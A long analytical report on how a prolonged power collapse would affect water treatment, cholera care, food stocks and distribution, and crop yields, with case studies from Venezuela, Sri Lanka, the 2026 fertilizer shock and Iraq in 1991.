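Disinfecting water with chlorine takes much less material. A liter of household bleach contains about 50 grams of chlorine, and clear water needs about two milligrams per liter, so one bottle treats 25,000 liters, enough drinking water for 23 people for a year. Bleach loses strength over months, but dry chlorine powder keeps for years. Manufacturers make chlorine by passing electricity through salt water. Small solar-powered units can do the same, so a town could produce its own chlorine if it had the equipment before the collapse.

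Some methods need no factory. Sunlight disinfects clear water in plastic bottles in about six hours, or two days when it is cloudy. In a trial in Bangladeshi villages, pouring water through several layers of old sari cloth cut cholera by 48 percent, because many of the bacteria cling to tiny animals, which the cloth catches. Slow sand filters of the kind Altona used in 1892 can work by gravity, though building one large enough for a city takes months.

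Treating the sick also takes few supplies. Doctors Without Borders' *Estimation of treatment resource needs* estimates what staff would need for an outbreak of 12,000 cases in a city of 600,000 people. The 120,000 packets of oral rehydration salts and 30,000 liters of intravenous fluid would together weigh about 33 tonnes, or two truckloads. Making sterile fluid, needles and tubing requires factories, but oral rehydration solution can be made with only a liter of clean water, six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt.

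Oral treatment alone would save most cholera patients. When a refugee camp in India ran short of intravenous fluid in 1971, the doctor Dilip Mahalanabis had his staff and patients' relatives give a solution of sugar and salts by mouth. About 3.6 percent of the patients died, compared with up to 30 percent who might have died without it. At that rate, Hamburg's 17,000 cases would have led to about 600 deaths instead of 8,600. People would need to know the recipe beforehand and have the ingredients. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Zimbabweans may have made little use of the solution partly because sugar and clean water had run out.

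Manufacturers produced about 80 million doses of cholera vaccine in 2025, according to WHO, enough to give one dose to 1 percent of the world's people. Shortages have limited outbreak campaigns to one dose per person since 2022. Vaccines could protect a city if the rest of the world kept working, but a global collapse would stop production and leave only the doses already in storage.

Wells are harder to provide quickly in a city. Humanitarian planners assume about 500 people per hand pump, so one million people would need 2,000 pumps, and drilling rigs need diesel. Hand-dug wells are quicker to make but easily contaminated. *Cholera Outbreaks in Zimbabwe* describes boreholes in Harare polluted by sewage from broken pipes. Pit latrines at least 30 meters from any well prevent much of this contamination, but a dense city has little open ground for them.

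Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, concluded that nearly everyone could get water, sanitation and other nonfood necessities in the short and medium term after a global loss of electricity. This is an estimate of what is physically possible, and it depends on people organizing quickly and knowing what to do. A generator for the waterworks is cheaper than most preparations. In February 2025, UNICEF supplied a generator and pumps to a Khartoum treatment plant to provide water for nearly 1.9 million people (UNICEF, 2025).

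## Food supply when transport, fuel and refrigeration stop

A healthy adult with enough water can live for a month or two without food, and much longer on half rations. Hunger therefore kills later than thirst, cholera or untreated kidney failure, but in a long collapse it threatens nearly everyone in a city.

### How food reaches a city, and where the stocks are

Wheat for bread is stored in farm bins or in grain elevators, which are tall silos beside railways or rivers. Trains, barges and trucks carry the wheat to mills, the flour to bakeries, and the bread to warehouses and then shops. People in most American cities eat about half their calories at home, mostly from grocers, according to *Supply Chain Resilience* (2017), a study by the nonprofit research organization CNA. Restaurants, schools and workplaces supply much of the rest, so if they closed, grocers would have to replace that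 food.

Switching food supplies from restaurants to households is difficult. *Demand Shocks and Supply Chain Resilience* notes that restaurants sometimes buy eggs in liquid form, which households do not. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American farmers poured away milk, and prices rose sharply once demand recovered.

Without deliveries, most shops would run out of food within a few days, according to a 2011 German government study by Petermann and colleagues that Florian Jehn summarizes in *The consequences of large scale blackouts*. Warehouses hold more. The accounts of Kroger, the largest American supermarket company, show stock worth about three weeks of sales, though this includes medicines and household goods. Nobody regularly measures how much food households keep, but one or two weeks' worth is a reasonable guess for rich countries.

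Panic buying would empty shops sooner by moving the same food into fewer households. If a shop holds three days of normal sales and each household tries to buy a week's food, fewer than half of its customers will get any.

Grain stores are by far the largest reserve. *How much food is there* collects several estimates of how long they would last. Between 2004 and 2008, world wheat stocks ranged from 2 months of consumption in May to 6.6 months in October, after the northern harvests. Food in homes and shops, together with wild and draft animals, might add four months. If people kept eating as they do now, the total would last about 6 to 11 months. Stocks vary by region, from about 4 months in Africa to 32 in Oceania.

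*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* argues that storing several years of food would cost governments too much and worsen malnutrition while they filled the stores.

### Food that people cannot reach or eat

After Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine had wheat stocks equal to 114 percent of its annual demand, but attacks and dangerous roads still kept food from reaching people. Cattle farmers slaughtered animals because they could not get feed. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, thousands of containers of supplies sat in the port of San Juan because drivers and diesel were scarce and many roads were blocked.

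As in these cases, bottlenecks after disasters tend to arise more in distribution than in production, according to *What could possibly go wrong?*, training material from the US emergency management agency, FEMA. CNA concluded that transport is the main obstacle to feeding survivors in an American city for at least the first two to four weeks. Fuel shortages make this worse because fuel itself often travels by road. Trucks carry nearly 40 percent of American fuel oil, according to IFP's *How to maintain food supplies in future pandemics*.

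Refrigerated food spoils before anyone can move it far. Food Safety Magazine reports that official US advice is for supermarkets to discard meat, fish and eggs that have spent more than two hours above 40°F. Livestock are another food reserve, but Petermann and colleagues expected many animals in closed sheds to die within hours or days once ventilation, heating and cooling stopped. Cattle on pasture would survive, and their meat would not need refrigeration until slaughter.

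Grain keeps for years if it stays dry, but people have to grind it or boil it for a long time before eating it. American flour mills produce only enough for about 560 kilocalories per person per day. Mills that make animal feed have several times the capacity needed to supply the rest, though workers would have to clean them and check the grain for mold. Grinding takes about 10 kilowatt-hours per tonne. If all 340 million Americans lived on corn, grinding it would take less than 0.02 percent of the electricity the country normally generates.

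If card terminals and cash machines stopped working, a government could give food away or issue paper vouchers, but every home would still need fuel to cook. Community kitchens would reduce the fuel needed because one large pot takes much less than a hundred small ones.

### How long American grain would last

More than a third of the corn Americans use or export becomes animal feed, and another third goes into ethanol, a fuel blended into gasoline. If both uses stopped, the same corn would feed people for much longer.

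Government surveys put American corn stocks on September 1, 2025, just before the main harvest, at about 1.5 billion bushels, or 38 million tonnes. A tonne of corn contains about 3.65 million calories. Emergency planners usually allow 2,100 calories per person per day, so:

Days of food = (38 million tonnes × 3.65 million calories) ÷ (340 million people × 2,100 calories) = about 195

The table applies the same method to wheat and to the corn stock after the harvest.

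| Stock | Billion bushels | Days at normal use, including exports | Days as the only food for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, September 1, 2025 | 1.5 | 35 | 195 |
| Wheat, September 1, 2025 | 2.1 | 380 | 265 |
| Corn, December 1, 2025 | 13.3 | 300 | 1,730 |

Even when corn stocks were at their lowest, the two grains would have fed the country for about 15 months. After a collapse in December, corn alone would have fed it for more than four years. These estimates don't account for spoilage, and people could not stay healthy on grain alone. People who live mainly on corn can develop pellagra, a deficiency disease, unless they cook the grain with lime or ash. Soybeans, which the United States also grows in large quantities, would supply protein and fat.

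Moving the grain would take a small part of the transport system. The country would need about 10,000 truckloads of corn a day, at 20 tonnes each. If every truck made a 2,000-mile round trip lasting four days, this would occupy 40,000 trucks and use less than 3 percent of the diesel that American vehicles normally burn. Trains and barges would use less fuel. A city of one million needs about 30 truckloads of grain a day and 150 tankers of drinking water.

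The world's cereal stocks at the end of a season, about 900 million tonnes, would feed eight billion people for roughly six months, but China holds about half of them. Japan and Egypt import much of their food and would depend on ships.

### A model of food supply without power

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of how a long power outage would affect food. Its system-dynamics model, which simulates how stocks change as goods flow in and out, connects the food supply chain to the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce.

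A grid failure can disrupt the food supply through all the other systems that food depends on. Trucks run short of diesel, and warehouses lose track of what shops need. Some people miss work because they cannot travel or have to look for food and water, which further reduces fuel supplies and deliveries. Shortages of fuel and drivers can also compound each other. If half the trucks have fuel and 80 percent of drivers come to work, deliveries fall to 50 percent of normal when managers can match drivers with fueled trucks, but to 40 percent when drivers and fuel are scattered at random.

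A simpler calculation than Blouin's shows why the length of an outage matters so much:

Days until stocks run out = days of stock ÷ (share of normal food eaten − share of normal deliveries)

Suppose a city has 21 days of food and deliveries fall to 40 percent of normal. The stock lasts 35 days if people eat as usual, or 70 days if they cut back to 70 percent of what they normally eat. A city could therefore get through an outage of several weeks on its stocks, but after a few months its survival would depend almost entirely on deliveries.

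### Venezuela as a test

Blouin and colleagues tested the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. The first ran from March 7 to 14 and affected all 23 states, disrupting transport, shops and oil production, according to Chatham House. Most cities went more than 90 hours without electricity, as CSIS's *Venezuela’s Man-Made Power Outage* reports. Much of the country lost power again on March 25, and on March 31 the government announced 30 days of electricity rationing, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Blackouts in Venezuela*.

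The effects on food were quick. Many households with electric stoves could not cook, according to Mongabay's *Days of darkness* (2019). Caracas Chronicles' *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (2019) reports that cattle and dairy farms lost half their sales in March because customers avoided food that needed refrigeration. Looters emptied hundreds of shops in the city of Maracaibo.

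The researchers concluded that the test showed the model's "predictive validity," and Jehn writes that the model accurately reflected the effects people observed. The test is useful support for the model's account of the first days, but much weaker support for a forecast covering a year, by which time stocks would be gone and workers hungry.

Venezuela's food supply was already failing before the blackouts. The head of the national dairy and livestock association told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that farms met only about 20 percent of the country's needs. Shortages had been growing for years as the country ran out of foreign currency for imports, according to FSIN, a network that monitors food crises. This makes it hard to tell how much of the drop in food consumption the blackouts caused, so a model could reproduce the total drop but attribute too much or too little of it to them.

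No famine was declared, though an economist quoted by the Inquirer had thought one very likely that year unless the political crisis ended. A UNICEF survey of children in 16 states found 6.3 percent to be wasted, or dangerously thin for their height, a serious problem but well short of famine. Imports continued, and millions of people had already left.

### Two American scenarios

Blouin and colleagues then applied the model to the United States. In one scenario, a cyberattack severely damages the grid, and engineers restore it within a few weeks or months. This outage is far longer than the week in GovAI's $100 billion attack. Food consumption falls substantially, but they conclude that the country could probably provide adequate calories for everyone if it distributed food fairly.

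The other scenario is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground that could damage electrical equipment across most of the continental United States. The researchers found that famine could follow if recovery took a year. According to Jehn, the grid loses 60 percent of its capacity in this scenario, and in the more pessimistic recovery, available food calories fall by more than half.

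If Americans eat about 2,500 calories a day, half would be 1,250, too little for most adults to survive on for a year. The grain calculation suggests that the country would still have plenty of grain and that the famine would result from a failure to process and move food, so better planning could prevent many of the deaths. The researchers estimated what could happen if the food system kept working roughly as it does now with much less power, but a government might change that system within weeks by sending fuel to grain trucks first.

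Other assumptions could make the result too hopeful. Petermann and colleagues considered a complete loss of power and argued that predictions beyond the first week are mostly impossible. Jehn thinks their scenario would resemble the pessimistic case or might end in societal collapse. The American model uses national averages, so it cannot show one city having food for months while another has none.

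*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* suggests that in milder outages, most machines might keep running on fuel already extracted or on microgrids, which are small local networks that can work without the national grid. A microgrid at a fuel depot or feed mill could help feed people far beyond the area it powers.

### Why distribution decides the result

Suppose the food supply falls to 70 percent of what people normally eat, or 1,750 calories a day each. If everyone gets an equal share, people lose weight but very few starve within six months. If half the population goes on eating 2,500 calories a day, the same supply leaves the other half with 1,000, and many of them die.

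The best evidence on prolonged half rations comes from an experiment in Minnesota during the Second World War. Thirty-six healthy young men ate about 1,570 calories a day for 24 weeks, roughly half their earlier diet. They lost about a quarter of their weight and became weak and depressed, but all survived. They had heating, clean water and doctors. Children, older people and anyone with cholera would do much worse.

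Rationing means giving each person a fixed share instead of letting shops sell to whoever arrives first or can pay most. Britain did this during the same war. Before the war, it had imported about two-thirds of its food. The government issued ration books, cut back livestock, plowed up pasture for crops and made millers leave more of the grain in the flour. Bread was not rationed until 1946, and infant mortality was lower at the end of the war than at the start. But Britain had working railways and telephones, and it had begun planning before the war.

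A country without power could distribute food through a simpler system. At 2,100 calories a day each, 5,000 people need about 20 tonnes of corn a week, or one truckload. A city of one million could have 200 distribution points in schools and churches, each with a paper list of the people it serves. Sending everyone to a few central stores would be much harder. Toby Hemenway, a writer on sustainable farming, warns of half a million hungry people converging on them and prefers that households keep their own supplies.

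India already has the shops it would need to ration food. About 500,000 shops distribute subsidized or free grain to some 800 million people, usually five kilograms per person each month, which provides only about 580 calories a day. Most shops now check identities electronically, but officials ran the program on paper for decades. An Indian city might therefore organize rationing faster than a richer city that has never needed it.

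People also have to believe that the next delivery will come. If they doubt it, those with food will hide it, and farming regions may refuse to send grain to cities. *Famine's role in societal collapse* notes that no stable democracy has yet had a famine, and that outside supplies can prevent one when local food production fails. This record is encouraging, but no democracy has had to feed its people through a year without power.

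Outside supplies would be scarcest in a worldwide collapse. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, found that the global food trade can withstand minor disruptions but is vulnerable to major ones, including a global loss of infrastructure. Importing countries would then have to make their stocks last until the next harvest. *The fragile state of industrial agriculture* estimates that later harvests would also shrink, with yields falling by 35 to 48 percent once farmers had used up their stocks of fertilizer and other industrial inputs.

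## Harvests without synthetic fertilizer, diesel and electric irrigation

Farmers now harvest far more per hectare than their great-grandparents did because they use synthetic nitrogen, diesel machines, pesticides, purchased seed and powered irrigation. A long global loss of electricity would interrupt the supply of all five.

The month of the collapse would affect the first harvest. If wheat is already fertilized and nearly ripe when the power fails, the farmer needs little more than diesel for the combine harvester, while a farmer who has not yet planted needs fertilizer, diesel and any irrigation for the whole season.

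### Nitrogen and the people it feeds

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins and chlorophyll. Air is 78 percent nitrogen, but its atoms come in tightly bound pairs that plants cannot split. Bacteria in the roots of legumes such as beans, clover and soybeans can split them, and manure returns some of the nitrogen that animals have eaten. Before the twentieth century, most farmers had few other ways to add nitrogen to their soil. Wheat grain is about 2 percent nitrogen, so a crop of eight tonnes per hectare, a good yield in western Europe, removes about 160 kilograms of nitrogen from each hectare.

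To replace it, fertilizer plants react natural gas with steam to get hydrogen, then pass the hydrogen and nitrogen over an iron catalyst at 750 to 930°F and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure, where some of the mixture turns into ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Only about 15 percent of the gas reacts on each pass, so compressors have to recirculate the rest. Most plants then combine the ammonia with carbon dioxide to make urea, a solid that is easy to transport by ship or truck.

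Vaclav Smil, an environmental scientist who wrote a history of the Haber-Bosch process for making synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, estimated that the process fed about 40 percent of the people alive around 2000. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put the share at 48 percent in a 2008 article in *Nature Geoscience*. They calculated that a hectare of farmland supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 a century later, mainly because of synthetic nitrogen.

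These estimates compare today's world with one that has the same diets and farmland but no synthetic nitrogen. They do not mean that half of humanity would die if the factories stopped, because people could eat much of the grain that now goes to animals, and farmers could plant more legumes. Soil also holds nitrogen from earlier years, so yields would fall over several seasons. At Rothamsted, an English research station, one strip has grown wheat without fertilizer or manure since the 1840s and still gives about a tonne per hectare. But Smil and Erisman considered only nitrogen, and a collapse would also cut off diesel and stop irrigation pumps.

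Food Ingredients First's *Strait of Hormuz crisis exposes fertilizer supply risks and food security pressures* cites a smaller estimate, from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), that nearly 1.07 billion people rely on food grown with imported nitrogen fertilizer. The estimate excludes people who rely on food grown with fertilizer made in the same country as the crop.

### Diesel, seed, pesticides and pumps

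Farms worldwide burn the equivalent of about 111 million tonnes of oil a year, according to data in *The fragile state of industrial agriculture*, and above-ground stocks hold about 147 million tonnes of diesel. That diesel would last about 16 months if governments kept all of it for farming, but only five or six weeks if everyone went on using diesel as usual. The second harvest after a collapse could therefore depend on how strictly governments rationed fuel in the first month.

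Without diesel, farmers would need animals and far more people. A worker with a scythe can cut roughly half a hectare of wheat a day, while a large combine can cut several dozen hectares. American farms had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and have only a small fraction as many now. Cattle can pull plows, but people would have to train them and make the harnesses.

Irrigated fields cover about 20 percent of the world's cultivated land and produce about 40 percent of its food. Much of this irrigation would continue where canals carry river water downhill to the fields. Farms that draw on deep wells are the most exposed, including many in India, where groundwater supplies about 60 percent of irrigated land. An Indian farmer whose electric pump stopped in the dry season could lose a whole crop, while one who lost only fertilizer would still harvest something.

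Most corn farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, because seed saved from a hybrid crop gives lower and less even yields. Companies grow seed a season ahead, so farmers could probably plant the first crop after a collapse if trucks delivered it. After that, there might not be enough seed of older, hardier varieties to plant all the land now in use. Farmers who ran out of herbicide would have to weed by hand or with animals, which would take labor from other work.

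### A statistical model of yields

Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated the combined effect of these losses in *The fragile state of industrial agriculture*, published in 2024. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometers across and collected data on each cell's crop production and the inputs its farmers used. They left out cells with less than 100 hectares of a crop, which contributed at most 3.2 percent of the harvest.

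For each crop they then fitted a generalized linear model, a form of regression that suits quantities, such as yields, that cannot fall below zero:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × share of land irrigated + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

The nitrogen term combines fertilizer and manure. The machinery term is 1 if farmers in the cell appear to plow with machines and 0 if not. Because the left side is a logarithm, each lost input removes a percentage of the yield that remains after the other losses. For example, in the model, going from the highest nitrogen use to the lowest cuts wheat yields by an estimated 45 percent, and the same change in pesticide use cuts them by 39 percent. A field that went from the highest use to the lowest for both would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or 34 percent, of its yield. Most fields use much less than the maximum, so the average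 loss is smaller.

Moersdorf and colleagues fitted the model to 80 percent of the cells and tested it on the rest. The measure of fit, McFadden's ρ², was 0.47 for corn, 0.40 for rice, 0.36 for wheat and 0.32 for soybeans. They regard anything from 0.2 to 0.4 as excellent. That rule of thumb comes from models of how people choose between options, such as ways to travel to work, so it is little help in judging how far a yield forecast might be wrong.

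They next changed the inputs to match a global catastrophic infrastructure loss. In the first year, farmers have enough fuel for their machines but only about a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticides, and they cannot run irrigation pumps that need power. From the second year, they have no machines, synthetic fertilizer or pesticides. The only manure comes from cattle kept to pull plows, one for every five hectares. Each animal excretes about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, so a hectare gets eight kilograms, a twentieth of what the eight-tonne wheat crop removes.

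| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Losses are greatest where farming is most industrial. Once stocks run out, yields fall by almost 48 percent on average in North America and Oceania and by 44 percent in Europe and South America. Parts of central Europe lose up to 75 percent. Most African countries lose less because their farmers use few inputs to begin with. Africa's average loss is still about 26 percent, probably because the calculation gives more weight to productive areas such as the Nile valley and South Africa, where losses are large.

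An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a fall of 60 percent. Moersdorf's team expects real losses to exceed its own figures because it had no usable global data on several factors that would probably increase them. The most important are seed supply, crop varieties bred to do well with plenty of fertilizer, and farmers' knowledge of older methods. Farm animals might also fall ill or lack feed, and people might leave the land. The model also tends to overestimate yields where they are already very low, and very low yields are what it has to forecast.

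Harvests are likely to fall further than the model's estimates of yield per hectare, because farmers may also plant and harvest fewer hectares. If yields fell by 48 percent and farmers could work only 80 percent of the land, the harvest would be 0.52 × 0.80, or 42 percent of normal, a loss of 58 percent.

Other weaknesses in the model could bias the results either way. It compares places that use many inputs with places that use few, and these also differ in wealth, roads and education. Some of the gains it attributes to fertilizer may therefore come from those differences. It also estimates that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides. The researchers found this surprising and suspect a problem with the data. If so, the estimated loss for rice is too small.

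The estimates also leave out adaptation. Farmers could rotate grain with beans or clover and fertilize with human waste. A person excretes about four kilograms of nitrogen a year, mostly in urine, so the world's population excretes about 33 million tonnes, more than a quarter of what farmers apply as synthetic fertilizer. Without fuel, moving waste to fields would be hard for large cities and much easier for villages. Spreading untreated feces would also add to the risk of cholera and dysentery.

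### How importing countries would fare

Jehn and colleagues used the same yield estimates to study food trade. They built a network from 2022 data in which countries are points and trade flows in wheat, rice, corn or soybeans are lines between them. In this network, if a country's yield falls by 30 percent, its exports to every customer also fall by 30 percent, and no country finds a new supplier.

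In the simulated infrastructure loss, most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports. For wheat, the loss is usually 20 to 30 percent, though some African and European countries lose 40 to 60 percent. China, Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt have some of the largest losses in tonnes. Groups of countries that trade mainly with one another stay mostly intact, and Russia slightly overtakes the United States and Canada as a wheat exporter because its farms use less fertilizer.

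The researchers call this the least change one could expect. They did not model export bans or the loss of ships and fuel, either of which could do more damage than the smaller harvests. A country that normally imports 60 percent of its grain would have 66 percent of its usual supply if imports fell by 30 percent and its own harvest by 40 percent. If exporters stopped selling altogether, the same harvest would leave it with 24 percent.

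Whether exporters had food left to sell would depend on how much grain they fed to animals. The United States grows around 400 million tonnes of corn a year. Half of that would still supply nearly three times the calories Americans need, so the country could feed everyone at home and keep exporting if it gave up most of its grain-fed meat and ethanol. A government facing hungry voters might ban exports anyway. Importers would do better to secure an agreement before the disaster than to appeal for food afterwards, and Jehn's team recommends trade agreements that cover such catastrophes. For transport, the team mentions fitting sails to ships and running engines on gas made from wood.

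### From lost yield to people fed

It is tempting to assume that if yields fall by 40 percent, 40 percent of people will starve. The world grows much more grain than people eat, so this is wrong. FAO expects a cereal harvest of 2,999 million tonnes in 2026, according to WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026). At about 3.5 million calories per tonne:

(2,999 million tonnes × 3.5 million calories) ÷ (8.2 billion people × 365 days) = about 3,500 calories per person per day

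That is two-thirds more than the 2,100-calorie emergency ration, before counting any other food. People eat a little over 40 percent of the grain directly. Animals eat more than a third, and the rest becomes fuel, industrial products, seed or waste. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that about 12 percent of the calories in animal feed reach people as meat, milk and eggs.

The table compares two ways of using a smaller harvest. In the middle column, farmers and factories go on using the same share of crops for feed and fuel as they do now, and the whole food supply, about 2,950 calories per person, shrinks with the harvest. In the last column, people get all the grain except a fifth that goes to seed, spoilage and milling losses. That leaves 2,800 calories a day in a normal year. Other plant foods add about 1,100, and fish and grazing animals add perhaps 100 more:

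Calories per person per day = (2,800 + 1,100) × share of normal harvest + 100

| Fall in harvest | Calories per person per day, same use of feed and fuel | Calories per person per day, grain goes to people first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,950 | 4,000 |
| 40% | 1,770 | 2,440 |
| 48% | 1,530 | 2,130 |
| 60% | 1,180 | 1,660 |

If harvests fall 40 percent with no change in feed or fuel, the average supply is 1,770 calories per person per day, enough to give 84 percent of people a full ration. If the grain goes to people first, there is more than enough for everyone. These figures leave out soybean meal, most of which now goes to animals, so the true margin is probably a little wider.

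If the harvest fell by about 49 percent, the world would have just enough food for everyone, assuming perfect sharing. Moersdorf estimates a 48 percent loss of corn and wheat after stocks run out. If real losses are larger, as her team expects, there would be too little food even with perfect sharing. A 60 percent loss would leave full rations for 79 percent of people and nothing for the other 21 percent, about 1.7 billion, unless everyone ate less.

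This arithmetic is based on perfect sharing of the world's food, so it gives only a lower limit on how many people would go hungry. A surplus in Iowa cannot help someone in Cairo if no ship sails. Farmers could stop feeding grain to chickens and pigs within weeks, which would free it for people, and Jehn's team suggests converting some biofuel plants to make food.

### Sri Lanka, 2021

In the spring of 2021 Sri Lanka's president banned imports of synthetic fertilizer and pesticides, partly to save foreign currency, and told farmers to switch to organic methods. The government reversed most of the ban that November, but by then many farmers had planted their main rice crop with very little fertilizer. The country harvested about three million tonnes of unmilled rice in 2022, roughly 40 percent less than the year before. The ban also helped bring down the government, according to The Jerusalem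 Post (2026).

Sri Lanka suffered widespread hunger but no famine, because it could import rice and get credit and aid from India and others. The harvest also suffered because the country had run out of foreign currency. Farmers could not get enough fertilizer even after the ban on it ended, and fuel ran short in 2022.

The loss is still informative because Sri Lankan farmers kept most of their tractors and canals. The statistical model predicts that rice yields would fall by only 35 percent if farmers lost fertilizer, pesticides, machines and powered irrigation together. One country's bad year isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the model underestimates rice losses.

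### The fertilizer shock of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which responded by nearly closing the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. Nearly a third of the world's fertilizer trade normally passes through the strait. AP's *The war in Iran sparks a global fertilizer shortage* (2026) reports that the war restricted about 30 percent of the global urea trade just as farmers in the Northern Hemisphere began planting. Ethiopia was among the most exposed countries because it gets more than 90 percent of its nitrogen fertilizer from the Gulf.

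The price of urea in Egypt rose quickly, from between $400 and $490 a tonne before the war to about $700, according to Ya Libnan's *It's not just oil and gas* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. An investment manager told CNBC that farmers can skip a season of potash or phosphate, the other main fertilizers, but not a season of nitrogen. Crops take up much of their nitrogen early in growth, and FAO (2026) noted that shipments missed in March and April could not reach fields whose planting season had passed.

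By May, farmers in Thailand, the Philippines, Bangladesh and Australia were planting less or using less fertilizer, according to Iran International's *Hormuz crisis pushes up fertilizer costs for Asian farmers* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post report. Svein Tore Holsether, who runs the fertilizer company Yara, told the BBC the world might lose up to ten billion meals a week. That would be about 6 percent of all meals if everyone eats three a day. He also said some crops lose half their yield in the first season without nitrogen. Yara has an interest in making fertilizer seem indispensable, but his yield figure is plausible for heavily fertilized fields.

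The harvest held up much better than these warnings suggested. FAO expects a cereal harvest of 2,999 million tonnes, which would be the second-largest on record. Rice production is likely to fall by 2.5 percent, which FAO attributes largely to farmers' poor profit margins and bad weather linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. WAM's *Aggregate cereal production among LIFDCs forecast at 126.5 million tonnes in 2026* (2026) reports that FAO expects production in low-income countries that import food to rise by about 2 percent.

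One reason is that the shock was smaller than it sounds, because only about 30 percent of the world's urea is traded internationally. Losing 30 percent of that trade removes about 9 percent of production. Other suppliers could replace some of it, whereas after a global loss of industry there would be no other suppliers. China lifted a ban on urea exports at the end of May, according to Food Security Portal (2026). IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026) reports that urea and ammonia prices were returning to their prewar levels by September, although phosphate was still scarce.

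The other reason is that the last few kilograms of fertilizer add much less to a crop than the first few. Suppose a field yields three tonnes of wheat with no nitrogen, six with 75 kilograms and eight with 150. Cutting back from 150 kilograms to 135 reduces the harvest by perhaps a quarter of a tonne, or 3 percent, while cutting to zero reduces it by five tonnes, or 63 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Clock Is Ticking* warns that even a small cut can greatly reduce the harvest where farmers already use little fertilizer, as in much of sub-Saharan Africa. These farmers would lose less than Europeans if all fertilizer disappeared, but they are more vulnerable to a modest shortage or a rise in price.

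The 2026 harvest is therefore good evidence that the food system can absorb a partial shortage, but weak evidence about a total one. It may not show the war's full effect. At the end of October, Rahman (2026, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*) reported that analysts feared smaller harvests. In December FAO said high fertilizer and fuel costs were weighing on farmers' decisions about how much wheat to plant, so any larger loss would appear in the 2027 harvest.

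## Civilian deaths when power and water were attacked in war

In war, one side may destroy power stations on purpose, hit them again after repair, and keep out the parts and fuel needed to restart them. This makes war the closest real test of a deliberate collapse, since most of the disasters described so far began with a storm, a fault or a government's mistake, and nobody tried to stop the repairs. The test is imperfect because war also kills with bombs and drives people from their homes, and because most of the world keeps working. Iraq in 1991, Ukraine since 2022 and Gaza since 2023 also differed greatly in how much help could get in.

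### Iraq, 1991

In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States began a 43-day campaign to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and bombed power plants, fuel stores and communications across Iraq. *War, Sanctions, and Humanitarian Assistance* (Zaidi, 1994) reports that electricity output fell below 300 megawatts, about 4 percent of prewar capacity. Iraq was a largely urban country of 18 million people, most of whom had clean water before the war. It had imported about 70 percent of its food before the United Nations (UN) cut off most of its trade in August 1990.

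In the summer of 1991, the International Study Team's 87 researchers toured Iraq's 30 largest cities. Their report, *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), describes how the loss of power made children sick. Pumps slowed, and in five of the seven provinces surveyed, more than 60 percent of people no longer had tap water at home. Only one of the 18 water treatment plants that the engineers inspected ran at full capacity. Sewage works in Baghdad and the south had stopped, so raw sewage seeped into broken water mains and ran into rivers where people collected water. Of 158 samples of household drinking water, 106 contained coliform bacteria, a sign of possible fecal contamination. Hospitals had little rehydration fluid for the children who fell ill.

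Iraqi engineers quickly restored power to 68 percent of the 1990 peak by August, using salvaged parts and improvised methods. Water recovered more slowly, and the team concluded that shortages of spare parts and chlorine were a bigger obstacle than war damage. Supplying 18 million people with 150 liters each a day, at two milligrams of chlorine per liter, takes about five tonnes of chlorine a day. Dirty river water would take several times as much, but still only one or two truckloads a day. Zaidi recounts that authorities would not release first-aid kits until someone had removed the metal scissors, in case Iraq melted them down for military use.

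The team expected the water system to fall to 5 to 10 percent of capacity within months. That was too pessimistic, at least for Basra, where the system was running at half its prewar capacity two years later.

### How many Iraqi children died

The best-known estimate, from the same expedition, is in *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio, Chase and colleagues, 1992). The researchers chose 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households to represent the country. Interviewers independent of the Iraqi authorities asked every woman aged 15 to 49 for the dates of birth and death of her children born since the start of 1985. The survey recorded 16,076 children, of whom 768 had died. After the war began, children under five died at 3.2 times the earlier rate (confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7), which implied about 46,900 additional child deaths nationwide between January and August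 1991.

The causes of death fit the engineers' account. Zaidi, who took part in the survey, reports that deaths from diarrhea rose from 2.1 to 11.9 per 1,000 children a year, while deaths from injuries rose from 0.55 to 2.25.

Child mortality rose 5.3-fold in northern Iraq and 3.4-fold in the south, but only 1.7-fold in Baghdad. The whole country had lost power, so something else must explain much of the regional difference. The government was crushing uprisings in the north and south that spring, and hundreds of thousands of Kurds fled into the mountains. Baghdad's water supply had also improved by the summer. The Baghdad figure is probably a better guide than the national one to how losing power and water affected children.

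The survey estimated under-five mortality at 43 per 1,000 births before the war and 128 during the eight months after it began. Surveys like this depend on mothers reporting old deaths as fully as recent ones. If mothers had left out 30% of the earlier deaths, the true prewar rate would have been about 61, and mortality would have doubled instead of tripling.

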